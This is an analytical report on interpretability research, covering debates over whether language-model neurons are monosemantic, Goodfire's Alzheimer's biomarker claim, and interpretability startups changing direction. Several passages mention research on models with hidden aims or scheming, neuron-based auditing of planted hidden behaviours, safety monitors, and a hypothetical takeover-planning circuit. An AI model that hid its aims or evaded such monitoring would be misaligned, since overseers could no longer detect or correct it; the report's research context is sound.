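Researchers had given up on neurons partly because of examples that Cammarata helped to make famous. One was a neuron in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image model, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. It appeared to show superposition, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same one. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge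 Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

Other neurons seem to mix unrelated things because they developed in stages, a process Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then learned to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so the connection is clear only to someone who has watched the neuron develop.

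A determined person can find a link between the items on almost any list. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, made up an example in his newsletter Hyperdimensional to explain Cammarata's idea. His imaginary neuron responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, all of which Italy produces. That link might be what the neuron detects, or it might be a coincidence. Researchers can test this by predicting how the neuron will respond to things nobody has tried yet, such as Italian cheese and German insulin.

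Cammarata's experiments with InceptionV1 are harder to dismiss. He trained versions with later design improvements meant to help deep networks learn, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the improved version 99–100% were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons made them mix unrelated things, the smallest networks should have done so the most. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

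This is strong evidence that poor design caused much of the mess in InceptionV1, if other people agree with him about which neurons are easy to interpret. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more than an image classifier does.

Cammarata also has to account for *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), which showed that sparse autoencoders could split some of the original model's mixed neurons into cleaner features. The two results may be compatible, because an autoencoder could divide a V-shape neuron into one feature for cats' faces and another for car fronts even if the network treats them as the same thing. Researchers would then disagree about whether the narrower features or the broader neuron better describes what the network is doing.

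### Three percentages that measure different things

The essay became famous partly because of an apparent jump from 1.7% to about 90%. The 1.7% figure comes from a project Cammarata started at OpenAI. Hindustan Times reported a third figure, from his recent work on GPT-2 XL, the model OpenAI's researchers had studied in 2023.

| Result | Model | What the researchers examined | What they counted |
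|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | Neurons for which a short automated description accounted for more than half of the variation in activation |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons | Neurons with just one main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron "poles", in a preliminary audit | Poles with one main job, often with small related offshoots |

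The 2023 test was much stricter about weak activations than the 2026 test. In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron responds strongly to text about the Titanic and weakly to text about other voyages and steam engines. It would pass the 2026 test because it has one main function. But the description "the Titanic" might not predict the weak responses, and if there were enough of them, the neuron would have failed the 2023 test.

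The 90% counts poles, which are the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity. If a neuron detects Colorado when its activation is positive and legal contracts when it is negative, it has two clean poles but detects two unrelated things. If 90% of the 200 poles in 100 neurons were clean and the other 20 were distributed at random, only about 81 neurons would have two clean poles, and some of those would still detect different things at each pole.

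Qwen3-32B is also much newer and larger than GPT-2 XL. The 1.7% and 70% figures at least describe the same network, and with a sample of 500, chance would normally move the result by only about four percentage points. Most of the difference between them must therefore come from better tools and a looser definition, but nobody has measured how much each contributed. Someone could do this by running the 2023 test on descriptions written with today's tools, or by applying today's definition to the 2023 descriptions.

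Cammarata acknowledged much of this in a long note, writing that the share depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. He had removed the figure from a draft, but early readers wanted at least a rough number. Even so, the essay begins with the claim that "we" can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters, which is a strong claim given that the audits were preliminary.

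### How people reacted

Some of the most enthusiastic readers worked at OpenAI. Ball wrote that the day might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning, and an employee who posts as roon thought people might remember it as "a major moment in scientific history". Both were describing more than Cammarata had shown. Ball was more careful in his newsletter, where he warned that Cammarata might be wrong, or might be right about the neurons but wrong about what they mean for interpretability.

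thezvi collected these reactions and quoted an observer who had noticed that interpretability researchers were much calmer than OpenAI staff from outside the field. thezvi considered the essay good work that other people had hyped, and pointed out that the jump from 1.7% to 90% didn't compare like with like. OpenAI also explored buying Goodfire in the second half of 2026, so some of the loudest praise came from employees of a possible buyer. There is no sign that this influenced them, but it is a reason to give more weight to specialists without that connection.

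The best-known sceptic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thought Cammarata defined a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still looked mixed to him.

Nanda's other worry would remain even if every neuron had a clear label. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron that recognises pointed objects and contributes to a plan to take over the world only when a neuron for socks also fires. Someone who had correctly labelled both neurons might still miss the plan. Cammarata replies in the essay that explanations become easier as more of the network is mapped, because each neuron has to make sense alongside its neighbours. That is plausible for understanding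 a network in general, but a safety test has to find the rare combination of neurons that matters.

### Testing the claim

Goodfire followed the essay on 10 November with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model with 35 billion parameters. The model is a "mixture of experts", which means its neurons are divided into groups and a router sends each token to only a few groups.

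For each token, the researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen groups and set the rest to zero. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe what each neuron does, then tested whether a second model could use the description to predict when the neuron would fire. The second model was 95% accurate at picking out passages that activated the neuron.

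That test wasn't very demanding, because the alternative was random text. A judge who knows that a neuron detects Colorado can easily tell an article about Denver from a recipe. It would be harder to distinguish Colorado from Utah, or to notice that the neuron also responds to tornadoes, as one neuron in the paper occasionally does. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the descriptions would hold on inputs outside the data that Goodfire studied. Safety researchers care most about such inputs, because models may behave in new ways on them.

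Two of the other tests gave better results. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and substituted activations that a model had guessed from the neuron's description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, these guesses repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could repair. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult if they had misunderstood what the neurons detect.

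The paper's claims are more modest than the essay's. Tigges and colleagues found that a majority of neurons had only one kind of function, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but they wrote that some neurons really are polysemantic, meaning they do several unrelated things. Their main claim, that a short description can cover a neuron's important activations, doesn't depend on the 90% figure.

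inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tried the first experiment on 23 open models within three weeks. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. In every family of ordinary models (those without separate expert groups), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

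But the total number of neurons in Gemma 3 grew 36-fold from the smallest model to the largest, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody could read 286,000 labels, even perfect ones, to find out why a model chose one word. AI agents could read them, but Nanda's concern about combinations becomes more serious as the number grows.

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's model looked less sparse when one counted a group of neurons that is always switched on, which Tigges and colleagues had left alone. The model then had to keep 12% of its active neurons to stay within the limit, compared with the 7.8% in Goodfire's experiment. That is a useful correction, but it leaves most of the original finding standing. The title of inneratom-ai's post goes further than its evidence too, because a model could use a huge number of neurons that each have one clear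 meaning. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure in a later study.

The best outside support comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from an Anthropic research programme. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about password cracking and one about the Bible. In both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John", which refers to the program John the Ripper in the first and the author of the fourth Gospel in the second.

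Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's view that neurons are less tangled than they look. It doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could contribute unrelated concepts in different cases without ever combining them.

They then tried using neurons for safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had put into models. Neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, so a company that needs a monitor would in most cases do better with an ordinary probe. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for might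 want to start with the neurons.

Six weeks after the essay appeared, its general direction looks right, but outsiders have not yet tested its most quoted number. A small group could find problems almost immediately, largely because Goodfire tested an open model and described the method.

The episode also suggests that Goodfire has some freedom to change its mind. When Sequoia Capital interviewed Ho, it credited his team with "breakthrough results in resolving superposition" through sparse autoencoders. If Cammarata is right, superposition was never the main problem. A company that cared only about protecting its story to investors would probably not have published the essay. But the essay was also excellent publicity, and Sam Altman's particular interest in Cammarata's work suggests that basic research can raise a company's valuation even when no customer buys the results.

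### The Alzheimer's result

Goodfire's most prominent scientific claim comes from its work with Prima Mente. In its Series B announcement, Goodfire called the discovery of a new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers the "first major finding" in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, has 7 billion parameters. According to the biotechnology news site GEN, it was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of data on human DNA and methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes a cell uses. Some of the data came from cell-free DNA, short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Different kinds of cell have different patterns of tags, so Pleiades can estimate which kind of cell a fragment came from. GEN reports that fragments from brain cells and immune cells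 helped predict Alzheimer's.

Fragment length, the signal that Goodfire identified in Pleiades, is a biologically plausible marker. DNA in a cell is wound around proteins that protect parts of it when the cell breaks down, so the fragment lengths carry information about the cell and how it died. Cancer researchers were already using such patterns in blood tests, so only the application to Alzheimer's was new.

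The simple model that the two companies built around fragment length had an AUROC of 0.78, which means it gives a random patient a higher score than a random healthy person about 78% of the time. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect test would get 1.

How useful that is depends on where doctors set the threshold. If the scores of patients and healthy people follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of healthy people would catch about 42% of patients. Among 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, the test would correctly flag 42 patients and wrongly flag 90 healthy people. Only about a third of the positive results would be correct. Doctors couldn't rely on such a test alone, but it could be useful alongside others.

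Balsam's claim that the simple model beat published methods on a separate group of patients matters more than the score. A model can learn accidental differences between the patients and healthy people in its original data. This is a particular risk with fragment lengths, which can change with a person's age and with how long a blood sample waits before processing. If one clinic supplied most of the patients and processed its samples more slowly, the model might detect the clinic rather than the disease. Success on a second group makes this less likely, especially if different people collected the samples.

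No independent laboratory seems to have confirmed the result. Prima Mente shared first place in a competition run by the AD Data Initiative, but the judges assessed its AI for research on scientific rigour, originality and the chance of speeding up Alzheimer's research. They didn't repeat the fragment-length study on new patients. To confirm the result properly, another group would need to measure fragment lengths in new patients and in healthy people of the same age, handling everyone's blood identically. The study should also include people with other kinds of dementia, since a marker of damaged brain cells in general would be much less useful for diagnosing Alzheimer's.

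Goodfire described the same work more strongly to some audiences than to others, and most strongly when it announced that it had raised $150 million. In its research post, it presented the study as an early example of turning a model's mechanisms into a testable hypothesis, and called the test on patients a pilot. In a customer story, it wrote that its platform had "decoded" Prima Mente's model and identified a novel class of biomarkers, and mentioned the path towards FDA approval.

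This is the mild kind of exaggeration that critics predicted. "First" may be true, since few people had tried to discover biology this way, but the finding is a promising pilot and won't be "major" until other laboratories repeat it or doctors can use it. The headline of Cammarata's essay also goes further than its careful notes, although no funding round was near. Goodfire has mostly matched its claims to its evidence in technical writing but exaggerated in headlines. Two cases can't show that investors are responsible, especially since universities also put out excited press releases about small studies.

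### What other funders might have supported

Goodfire's record can't show what the same people would have done with other funding. Parameter decomposition began at Apollo Research, which depended on donations when Sharkey and his colleagues published the first version in January 2025. The work later moved to Goodfire, which probably gave it more computing power, but the research had started without venture capital.

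Donors had also funded some of the research behind the case for neurons. inneratom-ai credits Transluce, a lab with a much smaller budget, with showing in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful, meaning that a small number of neurons reproduces what the model does. Cammarata's essay followed 11 months later.

Goodfire's money may have made more difference to the scale of the research. Its researchers can run large numbers of AI agents on a network's neurons and collect activations from models with a trillion parameters, which few donor-funded labs could afford. But the retrained versions of InceptionV1 are small by current standards, and a university could have paid for them. Cammarata mostly needed several months to look again at a neuron he had seen hundreds of times, and an employer that didn't mind if nothing came of it.

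## Other organisations that changed their funding or their product

Goodfire has enough money to fund research that no customer is paying for. Most interpretability startups have had far less, and several now do something quite different from what they first planned. If they changed because they needed customers, that would support the critics' fears about Goodfire. But research also fails, and founders also change their minds, in labs that have no customers.

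### Leap Labs

Jessica Rumbelow started Leap Labs in 2023 with a seed grant of $195,000. She had attracted attention for her work on glitch tokens, strings of text that make language models behave strangely. A funder's summary of the grant, *Jessica Rumbelow*, describes a plan to automate interpretability methods for many kinds of model and to pay for long-term research with commercial applications. Open Philanthropy's *Leap Labs interpretability research* records a further $230,000 from that foundation, which brings the total from donors to at least $425,000.

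When it launched, Leap Labs said it was building "a universal interpretability engine". A user would give the engine a model, ideally with its training data, and get back a readable explanation of what the model had learned. If this had worked on the most capable models, it would have been very useful for safety.

By September 2024, Leap Labs was recruiting people to speed up scientific discovery from data. Its system, described in *The Discovery Engine*, combines deep learning with interpretability to find complicated patterns in a dataset, and needs only hundreds of samples. For example, a seed company might have records of soil, rainfall, fertiliser and yield from 500 fields. A model trained on them might predict yields well because it has learned that extra fertiliser helps only in wet soil. The company wants that finding, and doesn't need the model once it has it.

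Leap still uses interpretability, but explaining AI is now a means to another goal. This work may well improve its methods, but explaining a small model of crop yields seems unlikely to reveal much about hidden aims in a large language model.

Leap Labs gave commercial reasons for its choice of markets. It began with agricultural biology because the market is large and the data resembles that of the drug industry, which is harder to enter. It also chose materials science, starting with energy, because so many industries use it. Its motives may not have been only commercial, though. Rumbelow, posting on LessWrong as jessica mary, wrote that for her the real promise of AI was "massively accelerated scientific discovery". She also stayed in touch with the rest of the field and co-wrote the 2025 review with Sharkey and colleagues. Leap doesn't seem to have said whether it first tried to sell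 explanations of AI models.

### Tilde and Reticular

Tilde Research also started with a commercial use for interpretability. The job site Simplify reports that in 2024 Tilde used sparse autoencoders to improve AI-written code for the company Benchify, "with 99.9% precision". Precision normally means the share of a system's interventions that were right, so a system that intervened 1,000 times and was right 999 times would score 99.9% even if it missed another 5,000 problems.

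In July 2025 Tilde announced an $8 million seed round. According to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Tilde Research News & Updates*, Khosla Ventures led the round, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic also invested. Tilde has since worked on making models run faster. It released MoMoE, free software for mixture-of-experts models. The software reportedly lets a model in use process up to 70% more text in the same time, and it reportedly cuts memory use by up to 90%. Tilde has also advertised for a kernel engineer to write low-level code for AI chips. This work saves money for anyone with a large model, but it doesn't depend on interpretability.

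Tilde may not see this as a change. In its job advertisement *ML Researcher*, it says that understanding models can bring huge improvements in "throughput, performance, and safety". MoMoE is poor evidence for that claim, which may still turn out to be true, because good engineers can write fast software without interpretability. Faster and more capable models also make it harder for interpretability to win the race that worried Ho.

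Reticular has changed more obviously. VCBacked's *Reticular* records $500,000 from Y Combinator in December 2024. Y Combinator's *Reticular*, an early company profile, advertised "interpretable AI for drug discovery" and said that the founders had found the first interpretable features in protein models a week after a pivot. Drug discovery was therefore at least their second idea. In *Steerable and interpretable AI for protein engineering*, Reticular promised its partners that they could steer protein models towards the properties they wanted, and demonstrated this by steering a model towards brighter versions of a fluorescent protein.

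Reticular's research seems to have gone reasonably well. The company published a paper on using sparse autoencoders to interpret protein structure prediction at workshops of a leading machine-learning conference. Yang writes in *Scaling a Model in a Month*, an engineer's account of working at Reticular in early 2025, that Anthropic's interpretability researchers highlighted the paper that July.

By August 2026, Y Combinator's *Jobs at Reticular* listed a team of two and a new description, "Scaling Genomic AI for Embryo Selection". Embryo selection uses genetic predictions to choose between embryos created through IVF. Parents may pay for better predictions without caring how the model makes them. The new description doesn't mention interpretability, though Reticular may still use it. Specialists had noticed Reticular's research, so the change more likely came from a shortage of paying drug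 companies than from scientific failure. With two people and $500,000, the company couldn't wait long for drug companies to decide whether to buy.

### Sharkey's research at three organisations

Lee Sharkey's career is a better comparison, because he and some of his colleagues worked on the same problem at a venture-funded company, then at a donor-funded lab, and then at another venture-funded company. They wanted to divide a neural network into parts simple enough to understand.

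They began at Conjecture, an alignment company founded in London in late 2021. It raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from venture investors. Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* describes an experiment by Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. They generated data that resembled a network's activations but contained features they had chosen, with twice as many features as dimensions. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the data without giving it the features.

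The researchers scored the result by matching each real feature to the most similar one on the autoencoder's list and averaging the similarities. The autoencoder recovered the real features almost completely if training penalised it by the right amount for using too many features at once. Penalties across an almost tenfold range worked, and the list could be up to eight times longer than necessary with little harm. On a small language model, the results looked quite different, and the researchers couldn't tell whether they had found real features.

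They published this unfinished work so that others could build on it quickly, but Conjecture kept the code private. *Replication*, a post by outside researchers, says they wrote and released their own version because the original was proprietary. The delay was probably short, since someone at Anthropic had also repeated the experiment by then. Sharing the idea mattered more than withholding the code, since sparse autoencoders became the field's favourite tool and Goodfire later built its first product on them.

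Conjecture soon lost interest in this work and in November 2022 turned to "cognitive emulation", a plan to build AI that reasons in ways people can follow. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge did a little more work on autoencoders in early 2023, but *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* reports that they hadn't had much time for it. Many of the company's interpretability researchers left.

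Investors were probably not the reason Conjecture moved from autoencoders to cognitive emulation. Cognitive emulation was at least as far from a product, and the company's leaders were more excited about it. Conjecture did release a transcription service called Verbalize in early 2023, but it had nothing to do with interpretability.

*Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023) shows that all three researchers helped to launch Apollo Research. Apollo wanted to detect AI models that hide their aims, first by testing their behaviour and eventually by looking inside them as well. It relied mostly on donors. Open Philanthropy granted it $1.54 million in June 2023 (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*) and a further $2.18 million later (*Apollo Research general support*).

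At Apollo, Sharkey gave up on autoencoders, a method he had helped to start. He told Daniel Filan (2025), in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, that his team had kept noticing conceptual and practical problems with them. As an example, he told The Cognitive Revolution that a researcher may find separate features for cats in two positions even if the network treats all cats alike.

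The team's answer was parameter decomposition, which splits a network's parameters into pieces that add up to the original. Each piece had to be simple, and the network had to use as few pieces as possible for any one input. Without the simplicity condition, a single piece identical to the whole network would have been enough.

This change came from scientific disappointment at a donor-funded lab, without any customer asking for it or any investor paying for it. Goodfire was still selling access to autoencoders at the time.

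### Why the work left Apollo

By June 2025, five months after the first paper on parameter decomposition, Sharkey had moved to Goodfire with Braun and Lucius Bushnaq, who had also worked on the method. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Apollo had decided to concentrate on evaluations, which left his team "a bit in the lurch", though he agreed with the decision. Goodfire was a natural place to go, since Sharkey had introduced Ho and McGrath to each other before they founded it.

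Money probably mattered too. The first version of the method needed a lot of computing power because every piece was as large as the original network. Dividing a network with a million parameters into 100 pieces meant training 100 million numbers. The second version, published at Goodfire, uses much smaller pieces. For a 1,000-by-1,000 table of parameters, each piece needs only 2,000 numbers instead of a million. The work still requires a lot of computing power, and Sharkey agreed with his interviewer that private money could make a big difference to how far it scales.

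Apollo Research had hoped that donors would fund its interpretability work. Its *18-month update* (2024) complained that most interpretability research followed directions pursued by the frontier labs. It proposed that an organisation outside those labs improve interpretability methods and look for their weaknesses, and said Apollo wanted to become that organisation with the help of a large funder. It also said Apollo's leaders were spending a lot of time on fundraising, at the expense of technical work and management. Within about six months of the update, the core of the interpretability team had left.

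It isn't publicly known whether a large donor turned Apollo down, but its evaluations had obvious users. Apollo had tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and earned some income from governments and frontier AI companies. So a nonprofit with limited money kept the work that outsiders were requesting and dropped the work that had no buyer. Sceptics of venture funding predict this behaviour from companies with investors, but Apollo had no investors at the time.

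Goodfire has now supported the research for about a year and a half. In May 2026, Sharkey shared a Goodfire paper that used the research to interpret a language model's parameters. His team spent about two years at Apollo, so Goodfire has not yet shown that it will support the work for longer than Apollo did.

### Apollo becomes a company

In 2023, Apollo Research wrote that "in an optimal world" donors or public funds would pay for all its work. It was considering becoming a public benefit corporation, depending on how much donors would give and whether it could find a product that improved safety, such as interpretability tools. It was also wary of the incentives that selling a product would create.

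Apollo Research moved from a nonprofit to a new company in January 2026. It explained that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit (Apollo Research, 2026). The venture firm 50Y led a seed round, and Apollo set up a separate team to build products. The new company bought the intellectual property it needed from the nonprofit at a price based on an outside valuation. Donors would continue to pay for part of its research and governance work.

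Apollo's interpretability team left before the seed round, so investors can't have pushed it out. Four months after the conversion, Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) described research on scheming, monitoring software and governance work, but no interpretability team.

The update gives little support to the idea that investors quickly take over a research agenda. Apollo had made evaluations of current models its second priority, behind more basic questions, such as whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. Few customers for its Watcher software would ask for research on those basic questions.

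Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, now has to avoid the drift towards the product that he warned about in 2023. Separate teams should help, but the danger builds up over years. If Apollo's researchers who study scheming are still doing so after the company has had to meet a few sales targets for Watcher, that will be much better evidence that it has avoided this drift than anything available now.

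### Why the organisations changed direction

| Organisation | Original aim | Known funding | Notable research | Latest known product or work | Most likely reason for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leap Labs | Explaining any AI model | $425,000 in grants | The Discovery Engine | Finding patterns in scientific data | Larger markets and the founder's interest in science |
| Tilde | Applied interpretability | $8 million seed round | Autoencoders for code generation; MoMoE | Faster and more capable models | Unclear, and it may not see a change |
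| Reticular | Steering protein models for drug discovery | $500,000 | Autoencoders for protein structure | Genetic prediction for embryo selection | Probably too few buyers |
| Conjecture | Alignment research, including interpretability | About $10 million | Early autoencoder results | Cognitive emulation; transcription (2023) | Leaders preferred a new research plan |
| Apollo Research | Detecting models that hide their aims | $3.7 million from Open Philanthropy; later a seed round | Parameter decomposition; tests for scheming | Scheming research, monitoring software, governance | Focus on evaluations, then growing demand |

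Leap and Reticular both moved from explaining or steering models towards selling something else that models can produce. Tilde seems to be moving in a similar direction. This supports the sceptics, because it suggests that a small startup has trouble surviving on interpretability alone. It doesn't show that investors forced the changes, because a founder who can't sell one idea has good reason to become sincerely enthusiastic about another, and outsiders can't easily distinguish that from investor pressure.

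Scientific disappointment is the reason for these changes with the clearest evidence, and it affects researchers however they are funded. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, citing disappointment among its reasons. The team urged more researchers to work on practical tasks that give them empirical feedback. Goodfire makes a similar argument for working with customers, but the DeepMind team doesn't have to find customers or raise venture rounds.

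If a company changed direction for lack of buyers, it probably tried to sell its original product first, and old prices or trial customers would be evidence of that. If the cause was disappointing science, we would expect other groups to have lost confidence in the same methods at about the same time, as happened with sparse autoencoders. A lack of buyers seems the better explanation for Reticular's drug-discovery work, but this is a guess without sales records.

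### Missing failures

Startups that fail usually leave few records, because they rarely publish a final report and their websites disappear. Even a surviving company may just replace one line of its description, as Reticular did. Comparisons like this one therefore include too many companies that survived.

This can make drift look more common than it is. Suppose that, of ten interpretability startups, five keep their original aim and close, two keep it and survive, and three switch to something easier to sell and survive. Someone who looks only at the survivors will find that three out of five switched, or 60%, when the true figure is 30%. But neither the sceptics nor the optimists could take much comfort from the companies that closed, since they would have stuck to interpretability and found that it couldn't support them.

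Donor-funded organisations explain their decisions more often because they have to keep asking for money in public. Apollo's updates list its problems as well as its successes, and Open Philanthropy publishes its grants. Much more is therefore known about why Sharkey's team left Apollo than about why Reticular stopped working on drugs.

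## Legal form, contracts and conflicts of interest

None of the organisations that changed direction seems to have broken a legally enforceable promise. Founders who want to hold themselves or their successors to a mission can write it into the company's founding documents, its contracts or the terms of a grant. How much this helps depends on who can enforce the wording and whether outsiders can read it.

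### What a public benefit corporation must do

Goodfire and its Series B investor Salesforce Ventures both describe Goodfire as a public benefit corporation, but neither names the state where it is incorporated. Most American startups with venture funding choose Delaware, so Delaware law is the best guide to what Goodfire's directors probably have to do.

Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a company of this type to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. The benefit can be almost anything that helps people other than shareholders, including scientific or technological progress. Directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated benefit.

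The law doesn't set how much weight directors must give each interest they balance. Suppose a frontier lab offers Goodfire $60 million for exclusive rights to a training method, and the directors think publishing it would do more for safety but earn only $10 million. They could lawfully choose either. A decision satisfies their duty if it is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Few business decisions fail that last test. A director who owns shares would gain from the $60 million deal, but owning shares doesn't by itself create a conflict of interest here.

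This legal form therefore helps directors who already want to put the mission first. If shareholders complain that the board turned down a $50 million deal, the directors can answer that the law required them to consider more than money. The form does much less to restrain directors who want to take the deal. Goodfire's refusal to sell to OpenAI didn't test this, because the reported reason was commercial.

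Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares between them. (In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less.) At the Series B valuation, 2% of Goodfire was worth $25 million. The venture firms could easily reach that, but they are the least likely to complain that Goodfire gives too much weight to profit. An employee with $1 million in shares would need allies with another $24 million. Members of the public can't sue, even if the stated benefit is meant for them.

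A foundation could buy enough shares in a company to influence its decisions. The Omidyar Network, the philanthropic venture of eBay's founder, took a stake in Anthropic with the explicit goal of maintaining its ethical commitments, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). But a $25 million stake would cost more than twice what Transluce hoped to raise in a year, so a donor who cares about interpretability should probably fund the research directly.

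The company must also give shareholders a statement, at least every two years, of the board's objectives for the public benefit, how it measures progress, and how well it has done. Goodfire could use this statement to report how much computing power went to research on hidden aims. The company has to publish the statement only if its certificate or bylaws require it.

Delaware has also made it easier for a public benefit corporation to drop its mission. The Delaware Code (2017) had a section on the votes such a company needed for certain amendments and mergers, and a guide from AALS (2021), the association of American law schools, refers to a two-thirds vote. The current law no longer has that requirement, so the ordinary rules for Delaware companies apply. Founders can still write a stricter rule into the certificate of incorporation.

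### What is public about Goodfire

Goodfire's directors are legally required to weigh the benefit stated in its certificate of incorporation, which may be worded differently from its public mission statements. In its 2024 funding announcement, Goodfire said it aimed to "mitigate catastrophic risks". If the certificate says the same, a director could use it to argue for research on hidden aims. If it promises only scientific progress, selling new biomarkers might be enough to fulfill it.

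Nobody seems to have published Goodfire's certificate, but an outsider could probably get a copy. Zach Stein-Perlman obtained copies of Anthropic's certificates from the State of Delaware (Willison, 2026). The earliest, from 2021, commits Anthropic to developing advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which is so broad that almost any AI company could claim to be doing it.

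Goodfire also doesn't seem to have publicly named its directors or disclosed the rights it gave investors. A firm that leads a funding round often gets a seat on the board, so Lightspeed, Menlo Ventures and B Capital may each have one. A startup's certificate of incorporation usually shows how many directors each class of shares elects and who gets paid first in a sale. Other rights, such as a veto over selling the company, may be in private agreements between shareholders.

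### Anthropic as investor, rival and subject

Anthropic's $1 million bought about 0.5% of Goodfire in the Series A. If Anthropic didn't invest again, the Series B reduced its stake to about 0.44%, worth $5.5 million. It couldn't sue over the public benefit on its own, and its vote would rarely matter. An investment of that size wouldn't normally earn a board seat, though large companies sometimes negotiate special terms when they invest in startups.

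Anthropic has more influence over Goodfire through its other roles than through its investment. Dario Amodei's praise in the Series A announcement was probably worth more to Goodfire than the money, since other investors trust Anthropic's judgement of interpretability research. Anthropic also decides whether Goodfire can examine the internals of its Claude models, and competes with Goodfire for the same small group of researchers. If Goodfire found signs of hidden aims in Claude and published them, it could lose a valuable supporter and any future access to the models' internals.

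The conflict could also affect Goodfire's work at OpenAI, because Goodfire is analysing OpenAI's models while Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, owns some of Goodfire's shares. A confidentiality agreement should stop secrets from reaching Anthropic, but anyone reading Goodfire's findings about OpenAI would want to know about the stake. OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire creates a conflict in the other direction, because Goodfire's managers have a reason to stay on good terms with a buyer that might still pay billions for the company.

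*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that evaluators shouldn't depend on any one funder and that AI companies shouldn't sit on their boards. Anthropic provided about 0.5% of the $207 million raised by Goodfire, a startup, while Anthropic employees provided 32% of the 2025 revenue of Transluce, a nonprofit. Judged only by who provides the money, Transluce is more exposed to Anthropic than Goodfire is. The employees gave as individuals, though, and probably wouldn't all stop giving at once because their employer disliked a report.

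### What a nonprofit can and can't do

An American charity has no owners. It can pay reasonable salaries, but it can't distribute profits to its founders or donors. It also can't benefit private companies except as a side effect of its charitable work, which is one reason to charge AI developers market rates. FAR.AI, which studies deception probes, normally does this to avoid "subsidizing private actors".

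A charity can sell things, but it pays corporate tax on profits from any regular business unrelated to its mission, even if it spends those profits on the mission. Suppose Transluce made a $200,000 profit selling Docent to investment firms and the tax authorities judged the business unrelated. At the federal rate of 21%, it would owe about $42,000. A charity could lose its charitable status if unrelated business became its main activity, which limits how far a nonprofit can shift from its mission to selling a product.

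Donors can also restrict a grant to a particular purpose. A charity that receives a grant for mental health evaluations, for example, can't lawfully spend it on studying neurons. These restrictions hold managers to what they promised but give donors more control over the research. A lab that depends on restricted grants may therefore find it as hard to follow a surprising result as a company with a product to finish.

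### The fear of another OpenAI

A charity can also give up its charitable status or move its work into a company. Stella Biderman runs EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes free interpretability software. She told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that when she seeks funding from major foundations, they ask, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?"

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and received about $137 million in donations in its first four years, roughly a third of it from Elon Musk. Its mission also helped it hire. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, nine of ten leading researchers accepted jobs there for a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid. In 2019 OpenAI created a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, whose investors could earn profits up to a limit. Soon afterwards it released GPT-3 without publishing the source code. NYU Law (2026) reports that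 OpenAI has since finished converting into a Delaware public benefit corporation, and describes further litigation involving Musk.

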